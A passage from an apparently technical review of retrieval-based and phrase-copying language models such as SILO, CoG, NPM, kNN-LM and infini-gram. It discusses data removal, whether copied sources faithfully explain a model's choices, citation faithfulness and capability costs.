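*SILO Language Models* tested the effect of removing text from the datastore, using the seven Harry Potter books. For each book, it measured SILO's perplexity with the other six in the datastore and again with the whole series removed. The book under test was never in the datastore.

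| System | Average perplexity on the seven books |
|---|---|
| SILO without a datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO with other books, no Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO with other books and the other six Harry Potter books | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

The full datastore improved perplexity by 4.5 points, and removing the series eliminated 3.6 of those points, or 80%. In one example, SILO predicts the name of the wizards' prison in the sixth book by retrieving a sentence from the fourth. The retrieved sentence contains the right word but describes a different event, so it doesn't support the new text.

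Min, Gururangan and colleagues write that removed text is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction, but this holds only if the model was never trained on that text. CoG's main experiment doesn't meet this condition, because WikiText-103 was both the training text and the corpus. Deleting an article from CoG's phrase table would stop CoG from copying it, but GPT-2 and BERT would keep whatever they had learned from it, and CoG could still write parts of it with fallback tokens.

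Copying isn't necessary for withdrawal either. SILO uses a fixed vocabulary, and the same guarantee applies to a version that puts retrieved text in the prompt. That version closed only 27% of the gap to Pythia on average, far less than the kNN-LM version did.

Even with separate training text, someone has to find everything that needs removing, including quotations from a book that may remain in reviews and other documents. Developers face a similar problem when they try to make an ordinary model forget a work. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) searches the corpus for relevant passages by keyword and by exact match, and limits each work to 128 passages so that one repeated source doesn't dominate. Developers then have to change the model's parameters, whereas the owner of a datastore can delete what the search finds.

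A deleted item may still leave traces in the search index. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) compares what a system retrieves before and after a deletion, and describes how links built around the deleted item can continue to affect searches. Rebuilding the index from the remaining text should remove those links, but this takes time when the phrase table is large.

In a later system, *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner trains part of the model on private data and shares only the resulting parameters, which the developer can include or leave out. An attempt to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from the shared model had a success rate of 0.7%, and the paper recommends extra privacy protection for sensitive data. FlexOlmo gives owners more control than SILO does, but it loses provenance because the parameters don't point to any particular passage.

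SILO doesn't settle the legal questions. An owner's permission may still be necessary, and the system can still reproduce copyrighted text from its datastore. Min, Gururangan and colleagues suggest that owners could receive credit or payment when their text contributes to a prediction, but they don't propose a formula.

One option is to divide the credit according to the votes. In the earlier kNN-LM example, the neighbours supplied 0.2 of the first token's final probability of 0.275, or 73%. An owner whose book provided half of the neighbours' votes would get 36% of the credit. With CoG, all the credit for a phrase would go to a single document. That is simpler, but for a phrase like "in the United States" the payment would depend on tiny differences in score or on a random draw.

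## Whether the source explains the model's choice

CoG can identify the exact place it copied a phrase from, but that doesn't by itself explain why it wrote those words. The source would also have to be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A network trained to imitate human explanations could produce very plausible ones, but nothing would ensure that they reflected the model they were supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

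### The case for copying as explanation

The best argument for copying models is that they use their sources to compute the output. CoG compares the text so far with the entries in its table, selects one entry and outputs its words. A program like OLMoTrace, by contrast, looks for matching words only after another model has finished writing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that such matches don't explain how the model combined information from several sources, for example in a translation or a poem.

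Even a system designed to be interpretable may search for sources only after the response is written. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that cuts a response into chunks and averages the model's internal vectors over each chunk. A small network converts each average into the format of an index of about 11 billion chunks of training text, and a search returns the most similar chunks. This search is closer to the model's computation than a search for matching words, because it uses the model's own vectors. But the response would be the same if the index were empty, whereas CoG with an empty phrase table could write only with fallback tokens.

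Cao and colleagues make a similar argument for CoG-2, using the medical question about a solitary 16-year-old girl. At the last token of the question, before it processed any of the four possible answers, CoG-2 retrieved the correct diagnosis, schizoid personality disorder, from a passage that matches her. Finding it among 137 million phrases is impressive for a model built on GPT-2, and the passage contains a reason that a doctor might also give.

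However, the search also returned "Schizotypal personality disorder", from a passage that describes a need for social isolation and anxiety in social situations. This description fits the girl almost as well. The passage also mentions odd behaviour and thinking, while the question says that her thinking is organized and logical, so a doctor could rule out the diagnosis on that basis. CoG-2 didn't have to make this distinction, because schizotypal disorder was not one of the four options. Cao and colleagues show only these two phrases, although the search returns up to 128 candidates, and they don't give either phrase's score.

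It is also a single example from Med-USMLE, a test on which CoG-2 did no better than guessing and its phrases produced a net gain of at most about 11 correct answers. CoG-2 may have found equally well-matched passages for some of its many wrong answers. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing explanations of both wrong and right predictions, since an explanation that looks good only because the answer is correct has only been shown to be plausible.

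Something can take part in a model's computation without faithfully explaining the model's choice. A network uses attention weights to blend the parts of its input, so researchers treated them as explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim, and that models described this way need the same tests as any others.

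### What the similarity score leaves unexplained

A source shows which entry CoG selected but not why. CoG selects entries based on a similarity score, which is the sum of 768 products, one for each pair of corresponding numbers in the query and phrase vectors. Listing these products would not explain the choice, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose the query vector is (3, 1) and the phrase vector is (2, 4). The products are 6 and 4, and the score is 10. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the products to −2 and 12, but the score is still 10. Rotating all of a model's vectors this way would change the products without changing its choices, so the products can't be read as reasons for those choices.

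A useful explanation would identify which features of the two texts made their vectors similar. In the medical example, the relevant feature could have been the description of a solitary life. But both passages, as Cao and colleagues print them, open with the name of a disorder and then define it. An encoder that favoured names at the start of a definition whenever a question asked for a diagnosis might have retrieved both, regardless of the girl's symptoms.

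Some evidence suggests that encoders do rely on superficial features like these. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled tests on retrievers that compare texts by their vectors. The retrievers favoured short documents, repeated names, exact word matches and information near the beginning. When several of these biases favoured an artificial document without the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. This evidence is indirect for CoG and CoG-2, because the retrievers tested rank whole documents instead of phrases. It is more direct for CoG's first stage, where a retriever of this general kind selects the documents.

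Prototype networks for images, like phrase-copying models, are meant to make their choices understandable by showing the source examples behind them. ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs. It can then show, for example, that the bird's head resembles the head of a known species. This explanation is useful only if the network's measure of similarity roughly matches a person's judgment.

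Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the image parts ProtoPNet matches sometimes don't look alike. In one experiment, after they added noise too faint for people to see, ProtoPNet matched the prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than it had given the real head. It still identified the species correctly, even though its explanation no longer made sense.

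In their other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, they heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen when photographs come from different sources. They then showed the trained ProtoPNet compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The versions looked similar to people, but ProtoPNet computed a much lower similarity to the prototype for the uncompressed ones. It had learned to use the marks left by compression, but its explanations pointed to parts of birds and did not show this.

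Invisible noise can't be added to text in quite the same way, because a changed word or letter is visible. The compression experiment is more worrying for copying models, since an encoder could similarly respond to Wikipedia's formatting or stock phrases. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a reason for caution and don't reject prototypes altogether. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust, though less accurate.

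Copying still makes the unexplained part of the decision easier to study. Researchers can compare the selected passage with the one that scored second-highest, edit either one and see how its score changes. With an ordinary model, they would first have to find out which parts of the training text affected the choice.

### Many sources behind one answer

NPM adds up the scores of identical phrases, so the passage with the highest score may have contributed very little to the total. In its classification tests, a common word could occur thousands of times among the candidates NPM retrieved. Each example that Min and colleagues print shows one retrieved passage.

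Suppose the best occurrence of "great" has a similarity of 30 and 200 others each have a similarity of 25. Because NPM divides the similarities by 5 in these tests, the best occurrence supplies only 1.3% of the total. Without the division, it would supply 43%.

One solution is to show every occurrence with its weight, which NPM has already computed. This is practical for the tests of factual knowledge, where NPM searches only three passages. For classification, the full list could have thousands of entries. It would be more faithful than a single passage but much harder to understand. A compromise would be to show the fewest passages that together supply, say, 90% of the total weight. The list should also include occurrences of competing words, because the choice of "great" depends on how much weight "terrible" received.

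SILO has the same difficulty. Min and colleagues write that its datastore "offers per-token attribution for free", but their examples show only the nearest retrieved context. Because SILO uses kNN-LM, finding how much that context contributed takes further calculation.

### Deleting a source that has copies

A natural way to test whether a source explains the model's choice is to delete it and see what changes. If CoG copies "in the United States" from one article and an almost identical article ranks second, deleting the first makes CoG copy the same words from the second.

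With sampling, even an unchanged CoG can write the same sentence twice and give a different source each time. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption in the literature that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. CoG would fail by that standard, which seems a little harsh because the random draws did select different entries. CoG records exactly which entry it used, but its choice of words may not have depended on that entry.

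A source with duplicates can influence the model's choice even if deleting that source alone changes nothing. Suppose two identical passages each give a word a weight of 3 in an NPM-style vote, and a third passage gives a rival word a weight of 2. Deleting either copy leaves the first word ahead by 3 to 2, but deleting both makes the rival win. A test that deleted one passage at a time would therefore miss the influence of both copies.

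The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles this case better. It averages the difference each passage makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the passages. Whichever copy is added first is enough to make its word win, and the other copy then adds nothing, so each copy gets half the credit and the rival passage gets none.

An exact calculation normally has to consider every subset of the passages, and each extra passage doubles the number of subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much faster method that works for votes among nearest neighbours. It applies this method to ordinary models that read passages in a prompt, where the vote is only a stand-in for the model's real computation. The method should suit NPM better, because NPM actually chooses by such a vote.

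The other solution is to delete all the duplicates together. This is easy when they contain exactly the same words, but a fact can also survive in other forms. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied this in a model that keeps its factual knowledge in a separate database and reads the relevant entries before answering. They deleted facts along with all their known aliases, then tested the model with its database switched on and then off.

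Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the database off, so its parameters had retained almost nothing. With the database on, the rate was 0.7% for the database released with the model and 13.6% for one to which Raeesi and Roed had added related entries with the same answer. Before the deletions, the model had answered about 33% of questions correctly with this second database, so roughly two fifths of its correct answers survived.

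This model writes its answers token by token, so the evidence is indirect, but the experiment would work well on copying models. NPM can't output a phrase if every occurrence of it is removed from the corpus. CoG and CoG-2 could still write the phrase with fallback tokens, so a complete test of those models would also switch off the phrase table and see what they write.

### Choosing between phrases and tokens

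The source of a copied phrase also doesn't explain why the model copied anything. CoG ranks phrases and fallback tokens together, and both scores depend on what GPT-2 learned in training. In the Dune example, the article about the premiere can't show why CoG stopped copying after the second phrase or why it started again.

CoG-2 has one human-readable rule, a minimum probability for phrases, but the probability comes from learned scores. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a system that also combines a readable rule with a learned component, in this case to copy exact spans from a source text. The system first counts how many of the latest tokens match a run of text in the source, and it can copy only if the match is long enough. A learned component then uses the model's internal state to decide whether to start copying. Anyone can check the first step by comparing the texts, but the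 second is no easier to explain than CoG's choice.

A system can at least report how much of a prediction its sources leave unexplained. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, do this with PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes and a remainder. If $p_i$ is the vector of prototype $i$, $a_i$ its strength, $r$ the remainder and $W$ the table that turns vectors into token scores, then

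$$\text{token scores} = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i.$$

Each PRISM prototype is the centre of a group of similar contexts from the training text, so PRISM can't trace a phrase to a single place in that text the way CoG can. When the remainder supplies most of a token's score, the prototypes explain little of the prediction.

CoG could provide comparable information by showing the best fallback token and its probability next to each copied phrase. It could also generate the passage again with no phrases available. If the words were the same, the phrase table wasn't necessary to produce them, even though they originally came from it.

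### Correct citations that the model didn't use

An ordinary model can cite a source that supports its answer but did not influence it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

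Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short statements from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. When the model repeated a statement, it cited a randomly chosen document containing the added words 12% of the time. This rose to 57% for documents that it had previously considered relevant but hadn't cited.

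The 57% comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so it doesn't show how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents it as the share of citations that may be unfaithful. The test also relies on the assumption that citing a document with the added words is a sign of post-rationalization, and it covers only one model. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with a control that the original lacked.

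A copying model can't write a phrase first and choose its source later, so it avoids this kind of post-rationalization. Its typical failure is to copy a phrase from a source that doesn't support the sentence. If CoG put a phrase about *CODA* into a sentence about *Dune*, the *CODA* article would have causally affected the sentence without supporting it. The citation would still not meet Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires support as well as a causal effect.

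A subtler form of post-rationalization could still happen inside a copying model. Suppose CoG is continuing the text "The capital of Germany is". GPT-2 may have learned the answer from its training text, and its query could already reflect that answer before CoG searches the table. The search would then find a phrase that matches the answer. CoG would copy the words from the source, but the information that led it there would have come from its parameters.

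### A selection rule that people can read

Learned similarity isn't the only way to choose words from a corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use exact matching instead. Their method takes the longest run of words at the end of the text so far that also appears somewhere in the corpus, and counts what comes after it. If $s$ is that run, the probability of the next token $w$ is

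$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\text{number of times } s \text{ is followed by } w}{\text{number of times } s \text{ occurs}}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The old stone bridge was built in", and the longest part of its ending that appears in the corpus is "stone bridge was built in". This phrase occurs eight times, followed by "1932" five times, "1957" twice and "sections" once. The method therefore gives "1932" a probability of 5/8. Anyone with access to the corpus can look up the eight occurrences and repeat the calculation.

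The effect of deleting sentences is just as easy to calculate. Removing one of the five sentences with "1932" lowers that year's probability to 4/7, or 57%. Removing all eight matching sentences makes the method fall back to a shorter match, such as "bridge was built in". The search engine built for the method takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a run of tokens and find every occurrence in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The method can therefore show every source and the rule that turned them into a prediction.

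This explanation is faithful in a much stronger sense than those from CoG or NPM, but it still doesn't provide support. The five sentences with "1932" might all be about other bridges, because the method ignores everything before the longest match, including any earlier mention of which bridge the text is about.

On a corpus of 360 billion tokens, the method correctly predicted 47% of next tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a version that looked back only four tokens. It was right more than 75% of the time when at least 15 tokens matched. It was good at finishing long words and common phrases but not very good at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. Liu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't use enough of the context.

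NPM's encoder can use context in a way that exact matching can't. It connected a passage about the patron saint of Thessaloniki to a question about a church's location, but it provides no readable explanation for the match. Blending infini-gram with an ordinary neural model greatly improves infini-gram's predictions, but the neural model's contribution has no readable explanation either.

### Tests that could settle the question

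No published study appears to have tested whether individual sources faithfully explain the choices of NPM, CoG or CoG-2. The experiments that replaced NPM's Wikipedia corpus and removed the Harry Potter books from SILO's datastore changed many passages at once, so they can't show whether the passage printed beside an answer is the reason for it.

Deletion is the simplest test. Researchers often delete the parts of an input that an explanation identifies as important, but *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that this is unreliable when the explanation consists of abstract concepts. It may be unclear how to remove a concept, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model was built to handle. Deleting an entry from a phrase table avoids both problems, because the model is designed to work with different corpora and its input stays the same.

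Two standard measures could be adapted for this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses simple yes-or-no versions for parts of an input. Applied to a corpus $C$, a set of sources $S$ and a model that writes $f(x, C)$ after the text $x$, they would be

$$f(x, C \text{ without } S) \neq f(x, C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x, S) = f(x, C).$$

The two conditions are comprehensiveness, meaning that the output changes without the sources, and sufficiency, meaning that the sources alone are enough to produce the output.

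NPM passes both tests automatically if $S$ contains every occurrence of the chosen phrase and nothing else. It can't produce the phrase without those occurrences, and it has no other phrase of the same length to choose when they are all it has. The tests are more informative when $S$ is the single passage that a user would see, because they would show how often the answer depends on that passage. They would not show which features of the passage led the model to it.

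A good deletion test also needs a control. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) deleted a relevant passage from a model's prompt for 64 questions and compared this with sham deletions for 59 of them. The comparison helps separate the effect of losing the relevant passage from the effect of changing the prompt at all. The paper used only questions for which the passage had made a difference in earlier runs, so it could test whether the effect was repeatable but not how common it was. A test of CoG or NPM should instead choose its examples at random and include wrong answers.

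*Cited but Unused* (2026) changes a fact in a model's passages, including their titles, and checks whether the answer changes too. If the model keeps giving the original answer, the test classifies that answer as coming from memory. Changing the copied words would reveal little about NPM, which can't output a phrase that is no longer there. A more revealing test for copying models would keep the phrase and change the text around it.

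In the medical example, researchers could rewrite the passage so that people with schizoid personality disorder love parties and have many friends. They would then encode the passage again and compare the phrase's new score with the old one. If the score fell sharply, the description of a solitary life probably helped CoG-2 find the diagnosis. If it hardly changed, the match that makes the example convincing had little to do with the choice. The researchers could also change an irrelevant detail as a control, or make the passage about schizotypal disorder fit the girl better. The test would take little compute because only the altered passages would need new vectors.

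The third test would ask people to predict what the model will do. One group could see the text so far and five candidate phrases, each with its surrounding passage, and guess which phrase CoG will copy. Another group would see the same text and phrases without the passages. If the first group guessed more accurately, the passages would contain information about the model's choices that people can use. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this kind of test, known as forward simulation, as a way to measure how well an explanation matches a model's decisions.

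People might predict CoG's choice by picking the phrase they consider best, and they would often be right if the model is good. The test should therefore include many cases in which CoG chose a phrase that looks worse than the alternatives. It should also measure how well people predict the model's behaviour, not how well they perform a task with its help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust it and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

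Results from all three tests would probably vary from phrase to phrase. A long phrase that occurs once in the corpus should depend heavily on its source, while "of the" could come from almost anywhere in the corpus. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be completely faithful, and they recommend measuring how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For copying models, that could mean reporting separate results for long and short phrases, rare and common ones, and right and wrong answers.

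## What copying costs in capability

A model that can only copy can still write new text if it may copy single tokens. It can write any text whose tokens all occur somewhere in its corpus, so its main limit is how well it selects the pieces. For example, "The accountant forgave the lighthouse" may appear in no document, but each of its words appears in Wikipedia. CoG and CoG-2 don't need the corpus to write new text, because their fallback tokens can spell out any string.

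### New text needs short pieces

Novel text is harder to write by copying phrases from a corpus. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples. A corpus of 3 billion tokens can contain at most 3 billion triples, or one in 42,000 of those possible. Most possible triples are nonsense, so the corpus covers a much larger share of the ones people would actually write. But each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 50,000, while the corpus still has room for at most 3 billion. The more unusual a text is, the shorter the runs of tokens it shares with any corpus.

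| Text to write | Pieces a corpus could supply | What their sources could tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A film's release date, in the usual wording | One long phrase | The date, if the source is about that film |
| A sentence about a little-known bridge | Several short phrases | How people describe other bridges |
| A sentence in a language invented a minute ago | Single tokens | Nothing about the sentence |

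A copying model could write an original proof or a program with new variable names, but its sources would not show whether the proof or program was correct. CoG-2 already shows some of this tradeoff between capability and traceability, since it wrote best when ordinary tokens made up about 89% of its output.

### How a copied phrase goes wrong

Cao and colleagues attribute that result to the damage a bad phrase does. Sometimes every candidate has a low probability, or the random draw picks an unsuitable one. A bad token is often harmless then, because many good sentences can still follow it, but a bad phrase can introduce a wrong name, date and claim at once.

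Suppose an ordinary model makes a bad choice at 1% of tokens, while a copying model makes one at 3% of its phrases, each four tokens long. The copying model is slightly more likely to get four tokens in a row right (97% compared with 96.1%). But a bad phrase makes all four of its tokens bad, so in a text of 400 tokens the copying model writes 12 bad tokens on average, and the ordinary model writes 4.

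The bad text then becomes part of the input for the next choice. Models are trained mostly on passages that people wrote, so they are rarely trained to continue from their own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. FoSS should have less of this problem, because most of its later training uses text it has generated itself.

Even a well-chosen phrase, like the one from the *CODA* article, was written to follow different text. Suppose the best match is "She returned there in 1946" but the new text is about a man. An ordinary model can write "He", but a copying model has to find another phrase, use a shorter one or fall back on single tokens.

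Copying isn't responsible for every incoherent passage, since models of this size also write incoherently without a corpus. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the prompt describes a film crew choosing two neighbouring properties as the homes of two families. FoSS continues with scenes set at a school and mentions twice that filming would take several years. The fine-tuned GPT-2's continuation is no better, with the crew going to a long list of streets in 1950.

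### Better predictions, but no better writing

Most of the evidence on capability comes from kNN-LM, which adjusts an ordinary model's predictions using the tokens that followed similar contexts in a datastore. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the smallest GPT-2 with and without this datastore, along with TRIME, a later system that trains the model and its retrieval together. They gave each model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages from WikiText-103 and had it write the next 150.

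| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with datastore | TRIME without datastore | TRIME with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text (lower is better) | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| MAUVE | 77.3 | 79.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Perplexity of the generated text according to GPT-3 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Overlap with names in the real continuation (F1) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The datastores clearly improved prediction but left the writing about the same. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, and they preferred plain GPT-2 in 51% of cases and kNN-LM in 49%. They found the choice hard in 37% of cases and all agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. A test this small could have missed a modest difference, but its results don't suggest one as large as the gain in perplexity.

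Wang and colleagues found that the datastore raised the probability of the correct next token only 42% of the time and lowered it the other 58%. Perplexity can still improve, because blending limits losses much more than gains. They gave the retrieved neighbours a weight of 0.25. If the neighbours give the correct token zero probability, it keeps 75% of its original probability, and its log probability falls by 0.29. But if GPT-2 gives the token a probability of 0.01 and the neighbours give it 0.8, the blend gives it 0.2075, and its log probability rises by 3.03, more than ten times the largest possible loss.

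This trade-off helps a model predict existing text but hurts it when generating new text, where there is no single correct name to guess and the slightly worse choices at most steps accumulate. Wang and colleagues also found that as the text got longer, the predictions from the retrieved neighbours spread out faster than GPT-2's own. They suggest that generated text gradually moves away from anything in the datastore, so the search has fewer close matches to find.

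Their set-up may have made the datastore look less useful than it could be. It held the same text used to fine-tune GPT-2, so it offered little new information. The weight of 0.25 was also chosen for low perplexity, and Wang and colleagues suggest that generating text might need a weight that changes with the context. NEST later benefited from such a weight.

### Finding facts without combining them

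Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LM on 20 tasks using three ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters, so their evidence is much less dated than results from GPT-2. One datastore held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each improved perplexity on its own kind of text and worsened it on the other.

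The table shows scores for Llama-3 8B on some of the tasks that need reasoning or knowledge.

| Task | Model alone | With general datastore | With mathematics datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two facts) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.8 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| MMLU | 42.7 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.7 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
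| BBH (a collection of hard puzzles) | 39.7 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

The losses are small but consistent. Across these 11 tasks, three models and two datastores, scores fell in 56 of the 66 combinations. The average loss for each pairing of model and datastore was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Geng and colleagues write that the general datastore lowered scores on the questions drawn from Wikipedia by three points, but their tables show changes ranging from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.4.

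The "great memory" of the title also gave little benefit on nine simple classification tasks, where the general datastore raised Llama-2's average by half a point and left Llama-3's unchanged. One of the larger gains, nearly three points on film reviews, came from the datastore of mathematics textbooks. Geng and colleagues examined a similar case and judged it a coincidence, since even textbooks contain sentences with positive words.

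Their examples of individual errors are more informative. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the ordinary model correctly answered Tesco. With the datastore, it answered Asda because one of the nearest contexts was a news story in which the words "Supermarket giant" came before that name. Asked how many instruments were in a list of violins, trombones, a flute and trumpets, kNN-LM answered 10 instead of 11. The search had found places where a number came next, including a textbook passage on the number of strings of length 10.

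Questions that need two facts show the difficulty most clearly. An example is "Which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi lived as earl of Northumbria?" One passage might say that Copsi lived in York, and another that York stands where the Ouse meets the Foss. The second passage doesn't mention Copsi, so a search for text similar to the question is unlikely to find it unless "York" is first added to the query.

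Geng and colleagues then tried to make retrieval perfect by putting the test questions and their answers in the datastore. Llama-3's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on OpenBookQA, but only from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. They conclude that retrieval isn't the only problem and that these failures limit how well kNN-LM can reason.

The failures may reflect a problem with blending more than with reasoning, since the model only had to use answers already in the datastore. Geng and colleagues tried weights of up to 0.3 for the neighbours in their main experiments. At 0.3, even if every neighbour supplies the right token, a wrong token can still score higher once the ordinary model gives it a probability above 0.43. A model that selects a phrase outright doesn't have this problem.

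### Do these results apply to copying phrases?

kNN-LM's results on writing probably don't carry over well to CoG and CoG-2. In human comparisons, CoG and CoG-2 did better than an ordinary GPT-2, while kNN-LM did not. They also train their query encoders to match texts with useful phrases, whereas kNN-LM reuses vectors that its model learned for another purpose. Khandelwal and colleagues had proposed training its similarity measure as a next step. But training can't fully explain the difference, because TRIME also trains for retrieval and its writing didn't improve.

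The results on reasoning are harder to dismiss. NPM, CoG and CoG-2 choose what to copy with a single dot product, which can't combine two passages. An ordinary model also ends with a dot product, so any reasoning has to happen earlier, in the network that computes the vector. A copying model has such a network too, and in principle its encoder could work out "York" first and then search for the rivers of York.

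The best evidence that a trained search can do better comes from Godey and Artzi, whose models can copy single tokens from earlier in the context. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and encoded each document separately, so the network processing the question could use the documents only through the copying output. This output compares the current vector with one stored vector per document token.

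With five irrelevant documents mixed in, the models kept 90–97% of the accuracy they had when they could read everything. With 500, they answered 34–38% of questions exactly right. As a control, Godey and Artzi gave ordinary models access to the documents only through the stored states of their last layer. Those models got 14%, no better than a model with no access to the documents.

This arrangement is close to a phrase table, since documents are encoded in advance and a dot product is used to choose among their words. The test had only 200 questions, and a model may be able to answer some of them from one passage. The models could also write from their fixed vocabulary. Still, the results suggest that kNN-LM's difficulty with two-fact questions comes at least partly from its untrained similarity measure and isn't inherent to choosing words by search.

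A copying model that writes from left to right could instead write "Copsi lived in York" before answering, so its next search would start from a text that contains "York". NPM can't do this because it fills each blank in one pass. CoG and CoG-2 could, but neither paper tests it.

### Problems whose answers nobody has written

Copying should work worst when the corpus contains neither the answer nor anything like it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed such tasks to test whether language models do more than repeat familiar word patterns. They described the rules of invented languages to several ordinary models and asked for text in those languages, without giving examples.

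One task was to write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are very rare in English. A control prompt contained the same list of pairs, but the task was to write an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in the invented-language story and 0.2% in the English one. The model was evidently following the instruction rather than just repeating unusual letters from the prompt.

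The hardest task combined about 17 rules for translating sentences into digits and punctuation marks, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen, an open model, did best when it could reason at length before answering, and it sometimes matched the answer key exactly. Its median similarity to the key was 0.65, where 1 is the closest match, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for two other open models.

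Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether a lookup could have produced the answers. They ran infini-gram, the exact-matching method, over several large training corpora with 12 versions of the prompts for two translation tasks. Across all the corpora, it predicted a token from the correct answer for only one version, and for none when token order counted. Exact matching is the only copying rule that people can fully read, but it is almost useless for problems like these, which a trained network sometimes solves.

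The study tested no phrase-copying model, so it doesn't show that CoG or NPM would fail. Either could compose the answer from single tokens, but the phrase table would probably help little. A stored vector for "2" reflects the dates, scores and page numbers around it in the corpus, and no document there uses "2" the way the invented language does. This difficulty isn't unique to copying, since the ordinary models also did worse when familiar symbols were used in unfamiliar ways.

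The rare letter pairs in the story task do appear in the prompt. CoG and NPM copy only from their corpora, while CopyNet and the models of Godey and Artzi can copy from the prompt. Copying from the prompt is more useful for a new language or a new variable name. Its sources are also easier to interpret because they are part of the user's own instructions.

### The gap in scale

None of this evidence involves a large model that was trained to write by copying phrases. NPM started from RoBERTa, and CoG and CoG-2 started from the smallest GPT-2. The largest model trained to choose phrases in context from a corpus appears to be FoSS with GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' method of adding phrases to the vocabulary has been used with a model of 3 billion parameters, but its phrase vectors don't depend on the surrounding text. NEST works with a model of 70 billion parameters,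 but it adds copying to a model that has already been trained.

In 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues tested ordinary models including Llama-3 70B, which is 47 times the size of the largest FoSS, and GPT-4o, which purportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters. Both date from 2024, and ordinary models had advanced further by late 2026.

The gap in training data is just as wide. Xue and colleagues trained FoSS on WikiText-103, using only 15% of the data in the main stage because they lacked the computing resources for more. Godey and Artzi trained their models on up to 200 billion tokens, well over a thousand times the size of WikiText-103.

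It isn't clear how copying would fare at larger scale. FoSS improved as its encoder grew, but adding phrases to the vocabulary helped newer models less than it helped GPT-2. The model in *Kathleen Writes*, which has only 3 million parameters, wrote better with its own phrases than with foreign ones. The paper attributes the difference to the model's size, on the grounds that the ability to use unfamiliar material is known to emerge in larger models. If that is right, a new corpus can add more than results from small copying models suggest.

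None of these models follows instructions. NPM fills blanks, and the others continue whatever text they receive. Cao and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and leave larger corpora and instruction training to future work. An encyclopedia is a poor source of phrases for answering requests, so a copying assistant would need a different corpus or many fallback tokens.

The training looks feasible. Developers often train chat models using a score from a second model that has learned which of two responses people prefer. FoSS already learns from a similar score, although instructions don't affect that score.

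### Separating a cost from a lack of investment

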